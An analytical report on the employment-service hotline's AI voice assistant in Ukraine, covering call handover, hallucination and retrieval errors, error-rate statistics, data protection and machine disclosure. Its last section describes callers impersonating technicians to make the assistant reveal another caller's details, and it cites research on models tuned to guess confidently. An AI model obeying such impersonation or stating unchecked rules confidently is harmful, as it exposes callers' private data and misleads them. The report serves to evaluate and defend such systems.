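| How do I get a training voucher? | Yes | The conditions are public |
| Have you approved my voucher? | No | The answer is in the case file |
| Where is my payment? | No | The answer is in the case file |
| Which job would suit me? | In part at best | It needs current vacancies and a longer conversation |

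Calls about registration are the easiest for the assistant to handle. The Donetsk Regional Employment Center's *Looking for a Job or Need Government Support?* (2026) explains that people can apply through Diia, through the employment service's own app or online account, or in person. The Diia portal accepts applications at any hour, so someone who calls at night can register that night, and an operator could hardly do more for them.

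The documents a caller needs depend on their situation. Ukraine is Home's *Employment, business, and investment opportunities in Ukraine* gives the usual list for applying in person: an identity document, a tax number, and proof of education and work experience. A guide from the Ombudsman of Ukraine adds that a person released from prison needs a certificate from the institution, and a 15-year-old needs a parent's written consent to work. If the assistant recites the usual list without asking about the caller's situation, some of these people will go to the office without the right papers.

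General rules are enough to answer many questions about benefits. *The most popular questions to the State Employment Service from citizens*, a list from the local authority Chuguiv Gromada, has four questions: when payment starts, what the minimum is, how the amount depends on a person's insurance record, and how long payments last. The list is undated and its rates may no longer apply, but by those rates someone with eight years of insurance gets 60% of average pay. The assistant could tell a caller who had earned 12,000 hryvnia a month that this comes to 7,200, but not whether the service has recorded eight years of insurance for them.

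Neither party has said whether the assistant can search current job offers. If it can't, it could only have told Dmytro where to look for vacancies.

Some calls are official acts in themselves. In March 2022, people registered as unemployed in areas with fighting could phone a hotline if they couldn't attend their appointment. Staff took down the caller's name, date of birth and local employment centre, and passed the details on. The call then counted as confirmation that the person wished to stay registered, and the benefit continued, according to the notice reprinted in Profpressa's *Як підтвердити своє перебування у статусі безробітного*. The assistant, as ElevenLabs describes it, could not complete such a call because it is barred from case files. If the contact centre delivers services remotely, as the ministry plans, it will get more calls of this kind, and the assistant will be excluded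 from a larger part of the work.

An agency can sort its calls before it buys anything. The Czech Labour Office classified its call scenarios by difficulty and expected benefit (Kantorová and Koudele, 2026, *Virtuální asistentka Eva*). The Ukrainian ministry has not said whether it did the same.

### Passing a call to an operator

A handover begins when the language model decides that the call meets a condition for transfer. According to *Transfer to number*, ElevenLabs' instructions for its transfer tool, the company's customers write these conditions in ordinary language, such as "Caller asks about billing". For the hotline, a condition might be that the caller asks about their own payment or application. Because the model doesn't rely on a fixed list of keywords, "Why is my card still empty?" can trigger a transfer without containing the word "payment". But nobody can be sure in advance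 how the model will interpret an unusual sentence.

The assistant then checks that an operator is available, according to ElevenLabs' account of the pilot. The instructions for the standard transfer tool don't mention this check, so the hotline probably has an extra connection to the software that shows which operators are free. Twilio's *From AI Agent to Human Agent* (2026) instead describes a queue in which the next free operator takes the call. Twilio published this as a proof of concept in September 2026, months after the pilot began.

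In ElevenLabs' default transfer method, the system phones the operator, joins the operator and caller in a conference call, and removes the assistant from the line. ElevenLabs writes that each transferred call on the hotline comes with an AI-generated summary, so operators don't have to ask the same questions again.

How the summary reaches the operator depends on the telephone connection. With Twilio, the system can read it aloud to the operator before putting the caller through. It can't do this over a SIP trunk, where it can attach at most 256 bytes of data to the call. That is enough for about twenty words in Ukrainian, since each letter takes up two bytes. If the text is longer, the system drops all of it. ElevenLabs therefore advises customers to send an identifier that the operator's software could use to look up and display the full summary. The hotline may well do this, but neither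 party has said so.

ElevenLabs also claims that during the pilot "not a single caller was handed off to an unavailable line". This is plausible, but it would be true of any system that blocks every transfer when no operator is free, even if many callers who needed a person never reached one. Judging the handover also requires the number of callers who wanted a transfer and did not get it, which ElevenLabs doesn't give.

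The claim also depends on what "available" means, since an operator can be logged in but away from the desk. Synthflow, another supplier of voice agents, warns that a spoken summary may play to a voicemail greeting or an empty line. Its software can wait until a human answers, and it treats the transfer as failed if nobody does within a set time. ElevenLabs has not said whether its own count also requires a human to answer or relies only on the operator's status before the transfer.

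### The same call at 10:00 and at 22:00

Suppose a woman calls at 10:00 on a Tuesday because her unemployment benefit has not arrived. The assistant answers, recognises that the answer is in her case file, tells her it will transfer her, and connects her to a free operator. The operator reads the summary, confirms who she is and opens the file. If the service has an old bank account number for her, the operator can tell her how to correct it. The assistant has saved a little time at the start of the call.

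If all the operators were busy, she would presumably have to wait or try again. The published accounts do not cover this case, although it probably comes up every day on a busy line.

At 22:00 the assistant can still tell the caller when payments normally begin and how long they last, but it cannot see the old account number, and there is no operator to transfer her to. Unless the service has an arrangement it hasn't made public, she has to call again in the morning. She may then have to explain everything again, because nobody has said that operators receive summaries of the previous night's calls.

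The ministry says that the assistant handled 100% of calls outside working hours, which would include hers. A "handled" call can mean a settled matter for someone who wanted to know how to register, but it means she was told to call back. That is still better than an unanswered call, since she learns when to ring and what to have ready. An alert at 10:00 would leave her in much the same position, except that the assistant could not tell her when the operators would return.

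Neither the ministry nor ElevenLabs mentions a callback or a ticket (a numbered record of an open request). The State Tax Service of Ukraine offers callbacks to people who phone its contact centre outside working hours, through a service named "Leave a question – we will call you". The employment service could do the same without giving the assistant access to any case file. The assistant would note the subject and ask whether an operator may call back. It might not need to ask for the phone number, since ElevenAgents can attach the caller's number to some transfers.

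Callbacks take operators' time, and some people who would otherwise have given up will accept one. But they would also give the service a list of what the assistant could not finish at night, which would help it decide what to add next.

### When a handover goes wrong

A configuration mistake can leave callers unable to reach an operator. In ElevenLabs' tool, each transfer rule works only on the telephone connections for which the agency has set it up. If the agency sets up a rule for calls arriving through Twilio but forgets those arriving through a SIP trunk, the assistant cannot use that rule to transfer the SIP calls. Staff should call every public number and ask for an operator before the line opens, and again after each change.

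Callers also get stuck when the conditions for transfer are too narrow. An agency that counts calls finished without an operator as successes has a reason to keep those conditions narrow. If they are too broad, such as "the question is complicated", the assistant will transfer callers it could have helped, and they will wait twice. Operators could mark unnecessary transfers at the end of each call so the agency can adjust the wording of the conditions. Neither party has published figures for either mistake on the hotline.

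The summary can be wrong too. If speech recognition drops a "not", the operator starts with the wrong problem and can't tell from the summary, which still reads well. The language model may also leave out something the caller thought important. It makes sense for the operator to start by checking the main point with the caller, for example by asking "Your August payment hasn't arrived, is that right?" This takes a few seconds, and the caller still doesn't have to repeat the whole story.

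Distress is harder to handle with a rule. The veteran in the Donetsk centre's story asked about a training voucher, and an assistant could have explained the steps correctly and ended the call without noticing that he was about to give up on the training. Some callers will be in a much worse state. An agency can have the assistant transfer callers who show signs of distress during the day and give them a crisis line number at night. But a system that works from a transcript may miss distress that is only audible in the caller's voice. ElevenLabs and the ministry have not described any procedure for such calls.

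Letting callers ask for a person at once would prevent many of these failures, because callers often notice that a conversation is failing before the software detects it. The platform supports this, since ElevenLabs' instructions give an explicit request for a human as an example of a condition for transferring a call. It is unclear whether the hotline has such a rule. ElevenLabs writes only that the assistant hands over "when it makes sense to do so", which could leave the decision to the software.

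If the ministry let people choose an operator at the start of daytime calls, some would skip the assistant with questions it could have answered, and operators would have more work. The ministry could also count how many people skip the assistant to learn how far callers accept it. At night no operators are available, so the assistant should say early in the call when they will be back.

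## Keeping the answers correct

An operator who isn't sure of a rule can look it up or ask a colleague. A language model generates text that is likely to follow from what came before, and a sentence with the wrong percentage reads as well as one with the right one. A caller who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether "You will receive 60% of your average pay" or "You will receive 70% of your average pay" is true.

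Researchers call these fluent false statements hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues trace them to two stages of a model's development. In early training, a model that cannot tell false statements from facts will produce some false ones. Later, developers tune models to score well on tests, and most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only above a 75% chance of being right.

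Human feedback adds to the problem. People who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so the model learns to sound sure.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can avoid such errors on every possible input. The error rate could still be very low on the limited range of questions an employment hotline gets. The same paper cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely their answers are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Telling the assistant to say when it has no reliable answer should therefore help somewhat, but an agency can't rely on this for benefit rules.

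### Drawing answers from approved texts

The usual remedy for wrong answers is a knowledge base. The agency stores texts it has approved, and the software gives the model the relevant ones with each question, along with instructions to answer only from them. The published accounts of the pilot don't describe a knowledge base, though the hotline very likely has one.

There are two ways to supply the texts. According to ElevenLabs' *Knowledge base*, the platform can put a whole document of up to about 300,000 characters into the model's instructions. At 2,500 characters a page, that is 120 pages, which might be enough for the employment service's general rules. The model then has the full text available but must process all of it at every turn. For larger collections, the software searches for the most relevant passages and supplies only those, a method called retrieval-augmented generation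 (RAG).

Suppose the hotline uses retrieval and a caller asks, "I have eight years of insurance. How much benefit will I get?" ElevenLabs' *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes four steps between the question and the reply, and each can go wrong.

The software first rewrites the question to make it easier to search with, but speech recognition may already have introduced an error. If the recogniser misses the first syllable of *вісім* ("eight"), it writes *сім* ("seven"), and every later step uses the wrong number. This does no harm if the rules treat seven and eight years alike, but they may not. Repeating the number at the start of the reply, as in "With eight years of insurance", would give the caller a chance to notice a mistake.

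Next, the software turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has already done the same for every passage in the knowledge base. In the third step it looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, where q stands for the question and d for the passage:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

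The search can return a passage that closely matches the question but doesn't apply to the caller. A passage about people who resigned may score almost as high as one about people who were made redundant, because both discuss benefit amounts in similar words. The agency can limit how many passages the search returns and how far they may be from the question. Limits that are too tight may exclude the right passage, but loosening them too much gives the model rules that don't apply. The software also divides long documents into pieces, so the model may get a general rule without the exception in the next paragraph.

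Finally, the model composes the reply from the conversation and the passages. It can still mix up two rules, add something it learned in training, or answer before it has enough information. In *Building an effective Voice Agent for our own docs*, ElevenLabs reports that the voice assistant for its product documentation usually gave a seemingly relevant answer to a vague question, even though its instructions told it to ask for details. On the benefits line, the assistant can't work out an amount in hryvnia until the caller has mentioned their average pay, so any amount it names before then is made up.

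ElevenLabs' customers can set the software to search at every turn or only when the model triggers a search. Each search adds about 250 milliseconds, more than a third of the 675 milliseconds left in the earlier delay budget. But if searching is left to the model, it may confidently state a wrong rule without checking it. Searching every time is worth the delay for questions about money and deadlines.

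### When a rule changes

Outdated text is harder to notice than a failed search because the software still works as it should. If the government raised the minimum benefit on 1 January and nobody edited the knowledge base, the assistant would find the relevant passage and read out the old amount.

Adding the new text without removing the old version hardly helps. If the two differ by a single number, their embeddings are nearly identical and the search can return either. In *Deploying enterprise knowledge to voice agents*, ElevenLabs advises customers to remove superseded versions before uploading anything. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, the accuracy of an assistant's policy answers falls to 90% after an update because the assistant is retrieving old documents.

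When staff edit a document on ElevenLabs' platform, the software rebuilds its search index automatically. It can also keep its copy of a web page current, which helps only if somebody corrects the page on time. ElevenLabs suggests using a live database instead of stored text for amounts that change often. The hotline could look up the minimum benefit this way without opening any case files, since the figure is public and the same for everyone.

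A new rule usually takes effect on a fixed date, so the assistant will give wrong answers if the new text goes live early or late. The legal department could give each text an owner and a start date, and prepare the replacement before the law takes effect.

Automatic checks can miss outdated texts. In an account of how it evaluates an agent, ElevenLabs counts it as a hallucination when the agent gives information that isn't in the knowledge base. An assistant that gives last year's minimum from a text that hasn't been updated would therefore pass this check.

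### What "below 2%" could mean

ElevenLabs gives the pilot's factual error rate as "below 2%". The Ministry of Economy's announcement includes no error rate. ElevenLabs has not said who checked the answers, how many calls they checked, or how they chose those calls. It also hasn't said whether the rate is a share of calls or of answers, or whether leaving out something important counts as an error.

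If ElevenLabs used software to check the calls, the result depends on how accurate the software is. ElevenLabs' *Success evaluation* explains that the platform can have a language model mark each transcript as a success, a failure or unknown. The company compared this kind of marking with a person's judgement on 150 conversations with its documentation assistant. On whether the answers kept to the knowledge base, the two agreed in 83% of cases, so they disagreed on about 25 conversations. Software that disagrees with people that often can't establish an error rate of 2% by itself. If it caught only two in five errors and never flagged a correct call, it would report 2% when the true rate was 5%.

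A marker that reads only the transcript also can't detect transcription errors. If the caller says "eight" and the software writes "seven", an answer that is correct for seven years will look right, so somebody has to listen to the recording.

The number of callers who heard a false statement depends heavily on whether the 2% is a share of calls or of answers. If it is a share of calls, about 54 of the pilot's 2,698 callers heard one. If it is a share of answers, and a call has four answers on average, the chance of at least one error in a call is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, assuming that errors are independent, which would be about 209 callers. Both numbers are upper limits because the published figure is "below 2%".

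The rate also depends on which calls were counted. Some people hang up after the greeting, and others only ask for an operator. If half the calls contained no factual answer, a 2% rate across all calls would be 4% among the rest.

Leaving something out may be the most common way to mislead a caller without saying anything false. If the assistant gave a former prisoner the usual list of documents but left out the extra certificate they need, a check that counts only false statements would pass the call.

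Accuracy figures in this field are often published without a definition. In *Від ШІ-асистентів до ШІ-агентів*, its April 2026 guidelines on AI assistants and agents, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation cites a chatbot at the labour department of the US state of Georgia that has handled more than 2.5 million enquiries with a stated accuracy of about 97%. The guidelines don't define accuracy either, so this figure can't be used to show that the Ukrainian assistant makes fewer errors than the American one.

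### What a sample can show

Even with clear definitions, a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose staff choose 200 calls at random and find a false statement in three, a rate of 1.5%. Another 200 calls might contain one such error or seven, so staff couldn't conclude from the first sample that the true rate is below 2%.

The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with the sample. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of calls and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

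[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.015 and n = 200, this runs from about 0.5% to 4.3%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would put the lower end below zero, which is impossible for an error rate. The range shrinks slowly as the sample grows:

| Calls checked | Calls with an error | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
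| 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4.3% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% | 0.9% to 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 45 | 1.5% | 1.1% to 2.0% |

At an observed error rate of 1.5%, staff would have to check about 3,000 calls to bring the top of the range down to 2%, more than the assistant took in its first 80 days. Even a sample with no errors would need 189 calls to reach that 2% limit. ElevenLabs' figure may well be right, but a reader can't judge how precise it is without the sample size.

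These calculations assume a random sample. If someone chooses which calls to check, or checks only those that callers complained about, no formula can correct the result.

An error rate that is acceptable in a pilot can produce many wrong answers when the assistant takes more calls. If it took 20,000 calls a month, a quarter of the 80,000 the ministry is planning for, a 2% error rate per call would mean 400 callers with false information every month. Most might hear something trivial, such as a wrong closing time, but some would hear the wrong deadline for a benefit application.

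### A routine for checking the answers

Before launch, staff can write test questions with answers they have checked against the law. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), one model for this, contains 22,066 questions and answers drawn from the British government's website. According to its introduction, people's questions to government are often extremely specific to their own situation, so a test made only of general questions would be too easy. A good set for the hotline would include questions from the 15-year-old who needs a parent's consent and the caller who gives only some of the facts, along with some that the assistant should refuse to answer.

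*CIVI* (2026) looks more closely at why answers fail, testing ten leading language models on civic questions from three federal democracies where most people speak English. It measures overall accuracy, how often a model searches for information, how accurate it is when it doesn't search, and how often it cites official sources. Its introduction warns that accuracy in one country doesn't establish how reliable a model is in others, because the correct answers differ. A Ukrainian agency would therefore learn little from an English-language score, but it could use the method. For each wrong answer, staff could record whether the software searched, whether it found the right passage and whether the reply matched that passage. They would then know whether to correct the text, the search settings or the model's instructions.

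One correct reply to a test question doesn't show that the assistant will answer it correctly every time, since the model composes a new reply each time. ElevenLabs' *Agent Testing* lets customers run a test up to 20 times and see the share of passes. An assistant that gets a question wrong one time in ten has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing five runs in a row and a 12% chance of passing 20. An agency could run the questions about money and deadlines 20 times each and the rest fewer times.

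The platform uses a language model to mark these tests by comparing each reply with criteria and sample answers that the customer writes. "Explains the benefit correctly" is a poor criterion because the model may not have the correct rule to check against. "States 60% and asks for average pay before naming an amount" is better because it requires less interpretation.

After launch, staff need to listen to a random sample of real calls. Two people could separately mark each call against the current law, and a third could settle disagreements. For long documents, the digital ministry's guidelines recommend checking randomly chosen critical details, such as numbers, names and links, and sending the whole document back if any of them is wrong. In a phone call, the critical details would be amounts, dates and required papers. At five minutes per call, each of the two people would need about 17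 hours to check 200 calls.

An automatic marker can pick out suspicious calls for extra review. Staff would have to keep those calls separate from the random sample, or the error rate would look too high. To find out what errors the marker misses, they should also listen to some of the calls it passed.

The agency should measure error rates separately for high-stakes topics. Suppose 80% of calls are about simple matters, with errors in 0.5% of them, and 20% are about benefits, with errors in 8%. The overall rate would be 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2%, which hides the much higher rate for benefits. A random sample of 200 calls would contain only about 40 about benefits, so the agency should draw a separate sample of those.

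Caller satisfaction can't replace any of this, because someone who hears the wrong deadline in a pleasant voice may be satisfied until the deadline has passed. *The System Hallucination Scale* presents an instrument for measuring how reliable a system seems to its users, which is useful to know but doesn't establish whether the answers are correct.

Staff should repeat the tests whenever the law, the knowledge base, the instructions or the language model changes. Limebear's *Voice agent evaluation framework* recommends repeating tests after any change to the instructions or the model, because even a small change can affect how often an assistant completes its tasks. On ElevenLabs' platform, staff can also turn a call that went wrong into a new test. Staff should also keep the tests up to date, because after a change in the law, an old test would fail the assistant for giving the new, correct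 answer.

Limebear describes independent checks that examine a reply before it goes out. On the hotline, a simple check could catch some errors by holding back any amount in hryvnia that appears neither in the retrieved text nor in a calculation the software can repeat.

### Wrong official advice and who answers for it

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In March 2024 The Markup, a nonprofit news organisation, reported that the chatbot was telling them that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city, so a business that followed the advice would have broken the law.

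The mayor, Eric Adams, acknowledged that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online as a pilot. The city strengthened its warnings and told users not to treat the answers as legal advice. That protected the city more than the users, because people turn to an official service so that they don't have to check the law themselves. In January 2026 the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut the chatbot down.

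Responsibility was clearer in a Canadian case against a private company. Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer that travellers could claim a bereavement discount after their flight, which the airline's rules did not allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The correct rule was on another page of the airline's website, but the tribunal did not expect the customer to know which page to believe.

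The Ukrainian digital ministry's guidelines similarly assign responsibility for an AI agent's actions to the "process owner", the organisation or person in charge of the work the agent does. If an AI sales agent quotes the wrong price, the company must honour it or compensate the customer, and cannot defend itself legally by blaming the robot. This passage covers systems that act within set rules while people monitor them, and the guidelines include Diia.AI in this group. The hotline assistant also belongs in it, since nobody approves its replies before callers hear them.

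The guidelines are recommendations, so a caller who lost money couldn't rely on them alone in court. They also don't name the process owner for this hotline, which could be the employment service or the ministry. The two should decide which of them it is before a caller misses a payment.

Whoever is responsible also needs a way to find the people affected by a wrong answer. An error in the knowledge base can mislead everyone who asks about that rule until somebody corrects it, whereas an operator who misremembers a rule misinforms a few callers. The guidelines recommend keeping records of what users asked and what the system replied, for periods from 30 days to more than three years depending on the data. The employment service could use these records to find the calls in which the assistant gave the wrong amount and ring those people back.

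## Protecting callers and telling them they are speaking to a machine

The records that would let the employment service trace a wrong answer also contain what callers said about themselves. The assistant cannot open case files, but it receives everything a caller says, and someone asking about benefits may mention an illness or a husband at the front even if no one asked.

### What a call can reveal

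The caller's number usually reaches the phone system before anyone speaks. The caller's voice suggests a rough age and sometimes a home region. A caller who says, "I moved here from Kramatorsk, I have a disability, can I get a training voucher?" has disclosed two sensitive facts, and the assistant may need both to answer.

Some of these facts are more dangerous in wartime. A list of phone numbers belonging to veterans or soldiers' wives would be useful to Russian intelligence and to fraudsters. In August 2026, Ukraine's ombudsman explained on LB.ua how to complain about a data leak, and the guidance covered displaced people and soldiers' families in particular.

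Article 7 of Ukraine's personal data law bars the processing of health data, biometric data and some other kinds unless an exception such as clear consent applies. It doesn't list displacement or military service, though in wartime disclosing either could harm a caller more than disclosing a minor health problem such as back pain. A recorded voice mainly counts as biometric data when software uses it to establish who is speaking, and nothing published suggests that the hotline does this.

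### From the caller's voice to a stored record

Most of what happens to a caller's words on this hotline is undocumented. ElevenLabs' platform offers options at nearly every step, and the parties haven't said which ones they chose.

| Step | Published about the hotline | Possible on ElevenLabs' platform |
|---|---|---|
| Audio recording | Nothing | The customer can save the audio or not |
| Transcript | Nothing | The platform can store the text and have a model mark it |
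| Language model | Not which one | The text can go to a model from another company |
| Summary | Every transferred call comes with one | The summary can go to the operator's software |
| Access | The assistant can't open case files | The customer decides which staff can read transcripts |
| Storage and deletion | Nothing | The customer can set how long to keep records |

To measure the published error rate, someone must have listened live to at least some calls or, much more likely, kept recordings or transcripts of them.

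To delete a call fully, the employment service would have to delete every copy of it. If it erased the audio and transcript after 30 days but left the summary in the operators' software, any disability mentioned in the summary would still be on file. The company behind the language model may also keep its own logs for a while, and the contract would have to cover those too.

Deleting call records quickly protects callers but makes mistakes harder to correct. Once the phone number is gone, the service can't call back someone who was told the wrong amount. As a compromise, it could keep audio for a month, which is long enough to check a random sample, and phone numbers and transcripts for perhaps three months. After that, it could remove names and other identifying details from any transcripts it still wanted for testing.

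### What SOC 2 Type 2 and GDPR compliance establish

ElevenLabs writes that its platform meets public-sector compliance standards, "including SOC 2 Type 2 and GDPR". The two are quite different things.

SOC 2 is a report in which an independent auditor examines a company's controls, such as its rules for who can log in to its servers and its procedures for responding to a breach. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the company chooses whether to include availability, confidentiality, privacy and the integrity of its processing.

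A Type 2 report is therefore decent evidence that ElevenLabs runs its own systems with care, but the auditor wouldn't normally check how long the employment service keeps hotline transcripts, which of its staff can read them, or whether the assistant gives correct answers. The auditor may also leave out subcontractors, which could include the language model's supplier. An agency should ask for the full report and read the list of exceptions and the controls the auditor assumes the customer will operate.

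The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires ongoing compliance. It provides for certification of particular kinds of processing, but ElevenLabs mentions no such certificate. Compliance also depends on the customer, since an agency could use a fully compliant platform and still break the law by keeping every recording for ten years without a reason.

The other, vaguer assurance on record comes from Kruger Ruiz of ElevenLabs, who describes a solution with "enterprise-grade security, responsible AI" in the announcement by Ukraine's Ministry of Economy but names no specific measure.

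### Ukraine's data law and its delayed replacement

Law No. 2297-VI on personal data protection, from 2010, applies to a Ukrainian public body serving people in Ukraine, while the GDPR normally does not. Whoever collects data from a person must tell them who is collecting it, why, and who else will receive it. People can see their data and demand that the holder correct or delete it. They also have a right to protection against automated decisions with legal consequences, but this hardly matters on the hotline as long as the assistant only gives information.

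The rules on sending data abroad matter more. The law treats countries as safe destinations if they are in the European Economic Area or have signed the Council of Europe's data protection convention. The United States has not signed the convention. If the hotline's audio or text went to American servers, the employment service would need another legal ground, such as the caller's consent or guarantees of its own. The parties haven't said where the servers are.

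Parliament has been working on a replacement for years. Recording Law's *Ukraine Data Privacy Laws* (2026) reports that parliament adopted bill No. 8153 as a basis on 20 November 2024. It later passed a separate resolution on preparing the bill for a second reading. The bill was still being prepared in June 2026, and Ukrainianwall's *Зйомку на вулиці можуть заборонити* (2026) reported a lawyer's warning that it could restrict filming in public places and so hamper journalists. The old law therefore covered at least the first weeks of the pilot, and very probably still applies.

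Enforcement is weak too. The ombudsman supervises data protection alongside many other duties. ZMINA's *Ukraine to establish new personal data protection agency* reports that privacy complaints rose sharply in 2024 and 2025, and that the ombudsman initiated 35 criminal proceedings in 2025. A second bill, No. 6177, would create an independent commission to supervise data protection.

Pressure for change comes mainly from the EU. The European Commission's *Ukraine 2025 Report* found no progress in aligning Ukraine's data protection law with EU law, as quoted in EMPR.media's *Ukraine Made No Progress on Personal Data Protection Despite EU Requirements*. Adopting an aligned law is one of the conditions for accession, according to Practice Source's *List of EU requirements for Ukraine’s accession*. The hotline may therefore have to meet GDPR-like rules within a few years, and setting retention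 periods and writing a privacy notice now would take less work than sorting through several years of old recordings later.

Ukraine appears to have no statute in force comparable to the EU's AI Act, and the digital ministry's guidelines on AI assistants are not binding.

### Lodging an appeal by phone

Ukraine's Law on Citizens' Appeals lets people submit proposals, applications and complaints to public bodies orally, including by phone through designated contact centres and hotlines, so a call to a hotline can be a legal act. The caller must give a name and place of residence and explain the matter. The body must accept an appeal that meets the requirements, and normally has up to a month to deal with it, or 15 days if the appeal needs no further study.

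Few calls are appeals. In 2025 the State Tax Service of Ukraine received 937,608 enquiries by phone and accepted 4,100 oral appeals, about one for every 229 calls. At that rate, the employment hotline would get about 17 appeals a month out of 4,000 calls. The real number could be quite different, since people may have more to complain about when a benefit is late than when they want to know a tax rate.

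Under Article 5, an official "records (registers)" an oral appeal. Software is not an official, so on a strict reading a person, not the assistant, has to take the appeal. At night, the assistant could then only explain how to submit one.

A looser reading seems workable. The assistant could take down the name, address and complaint, read them back, and pass them to an official, who would register the appeal. The Cabinet of Ministers' instruction on handling appeals fits this arrangement fairly well, because it lists the telephone among the ways an appeal can arrive and has staff register appeals received outside working hours on the next working day. But it doesn't cover AI, and until a court or the government settles the question, the employment service would be safer having an official confirm the appeal with the caller.

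The minister's digital twin is a partial precedent. It accepts complaints, ideas and résumés, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Digital Affairs announced a partnership with ElevenLabs*, but that doesn't establish that the digital ministry registers those complaints as appeals under the law.

Suppose a man calls at 22:00 and says that staff at his local centre refused to accept his documents. If the assistant treats this as a question, it may recite the list of documents and end the call. He then believes he has complained, but no official knows about it and no deadline has started. The assistant should at least ask, "Do you want to make a formal complaint?" If he was challenging a decision about his benefit, different rules might apply, because the appeals law does not apply to matters covered by the law on administrative procedure.

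Appeals also need their own retention rule, because public bodies usually keep them for five years under the Cabinet's instruction, far longer than is justified for a routine question about opening hours. The appeals law bars officials from asking for personal details unrelated to the appeal, so the assistant shouldn't collect every caller's name and address.

### The EU's duty to disclose a machine

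Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. They must be told clearly, no later than the start of the interaction. This does not apply when the use of AI is already obvious to a reasonably attentive person.

This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report (2026) uses "applicable" for the date from which regulators can enforce a rule, which is often later than the date an EU law enters into force. The EU had postponed other parts of the Act through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, says the change left Article 50 largely untouched. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the article applies whatever the system's risk class,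 so a simple information line in an EU country isn't exempt for being low-risk.

Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Systems on the market before August must also comply.

The Act very probably doesn't apply directly to the Ukrainian hotline. It covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market and organisations in the EU that use them. It also covers providers and organisations outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. Millions of Ukrainians live in EU countries, and some may well ring the employment service from there. But the Act's preamble ties the rule on output to output intended for use in the EU, and a hotline run by the Ukrainian state for the Ukrainian labour market doesn't fit that description well.

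In Ukraine, the duty to tell callers they are speaking to a machine will therefore come mainly through alignment with EU law. *Україна — у четвірці лідерів євроінтеграції за оцінкою Єврокомісії* (h.ua, 2026) reports that Ukraine had opened four of six groups of negotiating chapters by 4 November 2026 but had closed no chapters. Ukraine's political goal is to finish the talks in 2027 or 2028, but the timetable is not fixed. Until Ukraine adopts an equivalent rule, telling callers is mostly a matter of policy.

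The ministry could follow the rule early with little effort. ElevenLabs also sells its technology in the EU, where phone agents must now tell callers they are machines, so its engineers will know how to add such a notice.

### The hotline's greeting

It is not publicly known whether the greeting tells callers that they have reached a machine. The ministry's announcement, ElevenLabs' case study and the launch report in Компьютерное Обозрение don't quote it. A journalist could find out by calling the hotline in the evening.

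The hotline's greeting should tell callers they are speaking to a machine, since someone who has just lost a job may not have seen the press coverage. The more natural the assistant sounds, the harder it is to argue that it is obviously a machine. Daytime callers may reach either the assistant or an operator, which makes it even harder to tell which one has answered.

Diia.AI uses the same supplier's voice technology, but according to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, its voice mode starts only after the user confirms it in the settings. InternetUA reports in *Голосовий помічник у Дія.AI* (2026) that the portal also saves the conversation as text, which the user can reread. A phone caller has no settings page and can't scroll back, so the hotline has to rely more on its greeting to inform callers.

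The greeting could be short: "Hello, this is the State Employment Service's automated assistant. I can't see your personal file. We record calls to check our answers. To speak to a person, say 'operator'." The sentence about recording should stay only if it's true, and at night the last sentence should give the operators' hours instead. The greeting takes roughly ten seconds, which is a drawback on a hotline promoted as fast, but it may keep some callers from describing an illness to a machine that can't use the information.

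### A foreign supplier in wartime

Ukraine has good reason to run public services on foreign servers, because a missile can destroy a data centre in Kyiv. A law that parliament adopted as bill No. 7152 allows public bodies to use cloud servers abroad for their systems and registers.

Dependence on a foreign company brings other risks. ElevenLabs could have an outage, raise its prices, drop a model or change its terms, and the employment service would have little say. The language model may come from a second foreign company. The ministries that ElevenLabs met in Kyiv also included those for health, education and foreign affairs. If several of them used its platform, one failure could disrupt seemingly unrelated services at the same time.

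An outage of the assistant would be worst during an air raid alert, when no operator can answer. A recorded message on the contact centre's own phone system could then at least give callers the address of the online service and ask them to ring later. The message should work without ElevenLabs or power in the operators' building. Staff could test it by switching the assistant off for an hour at night.

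The employment service can protect itself from being locked in to one supplier mostly through paperwork. It should keep its own copies of the approved texts, instructions and test questions in ordinary file formats, so that another supplier could use them. The contract should also require the supplier to give notice before a model changes, and to return or delete callers' data when the contract ends. The hotline contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has such terms.

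### Hostile callers and the case-file bar

Some callers will try to talk the assistant out of its instructions, for example by claiming to be a technician running a test and demanding that it read out the previous caller's details. Developers can instruct a language model to refuse such requests, but they can't guarantee that it always will.

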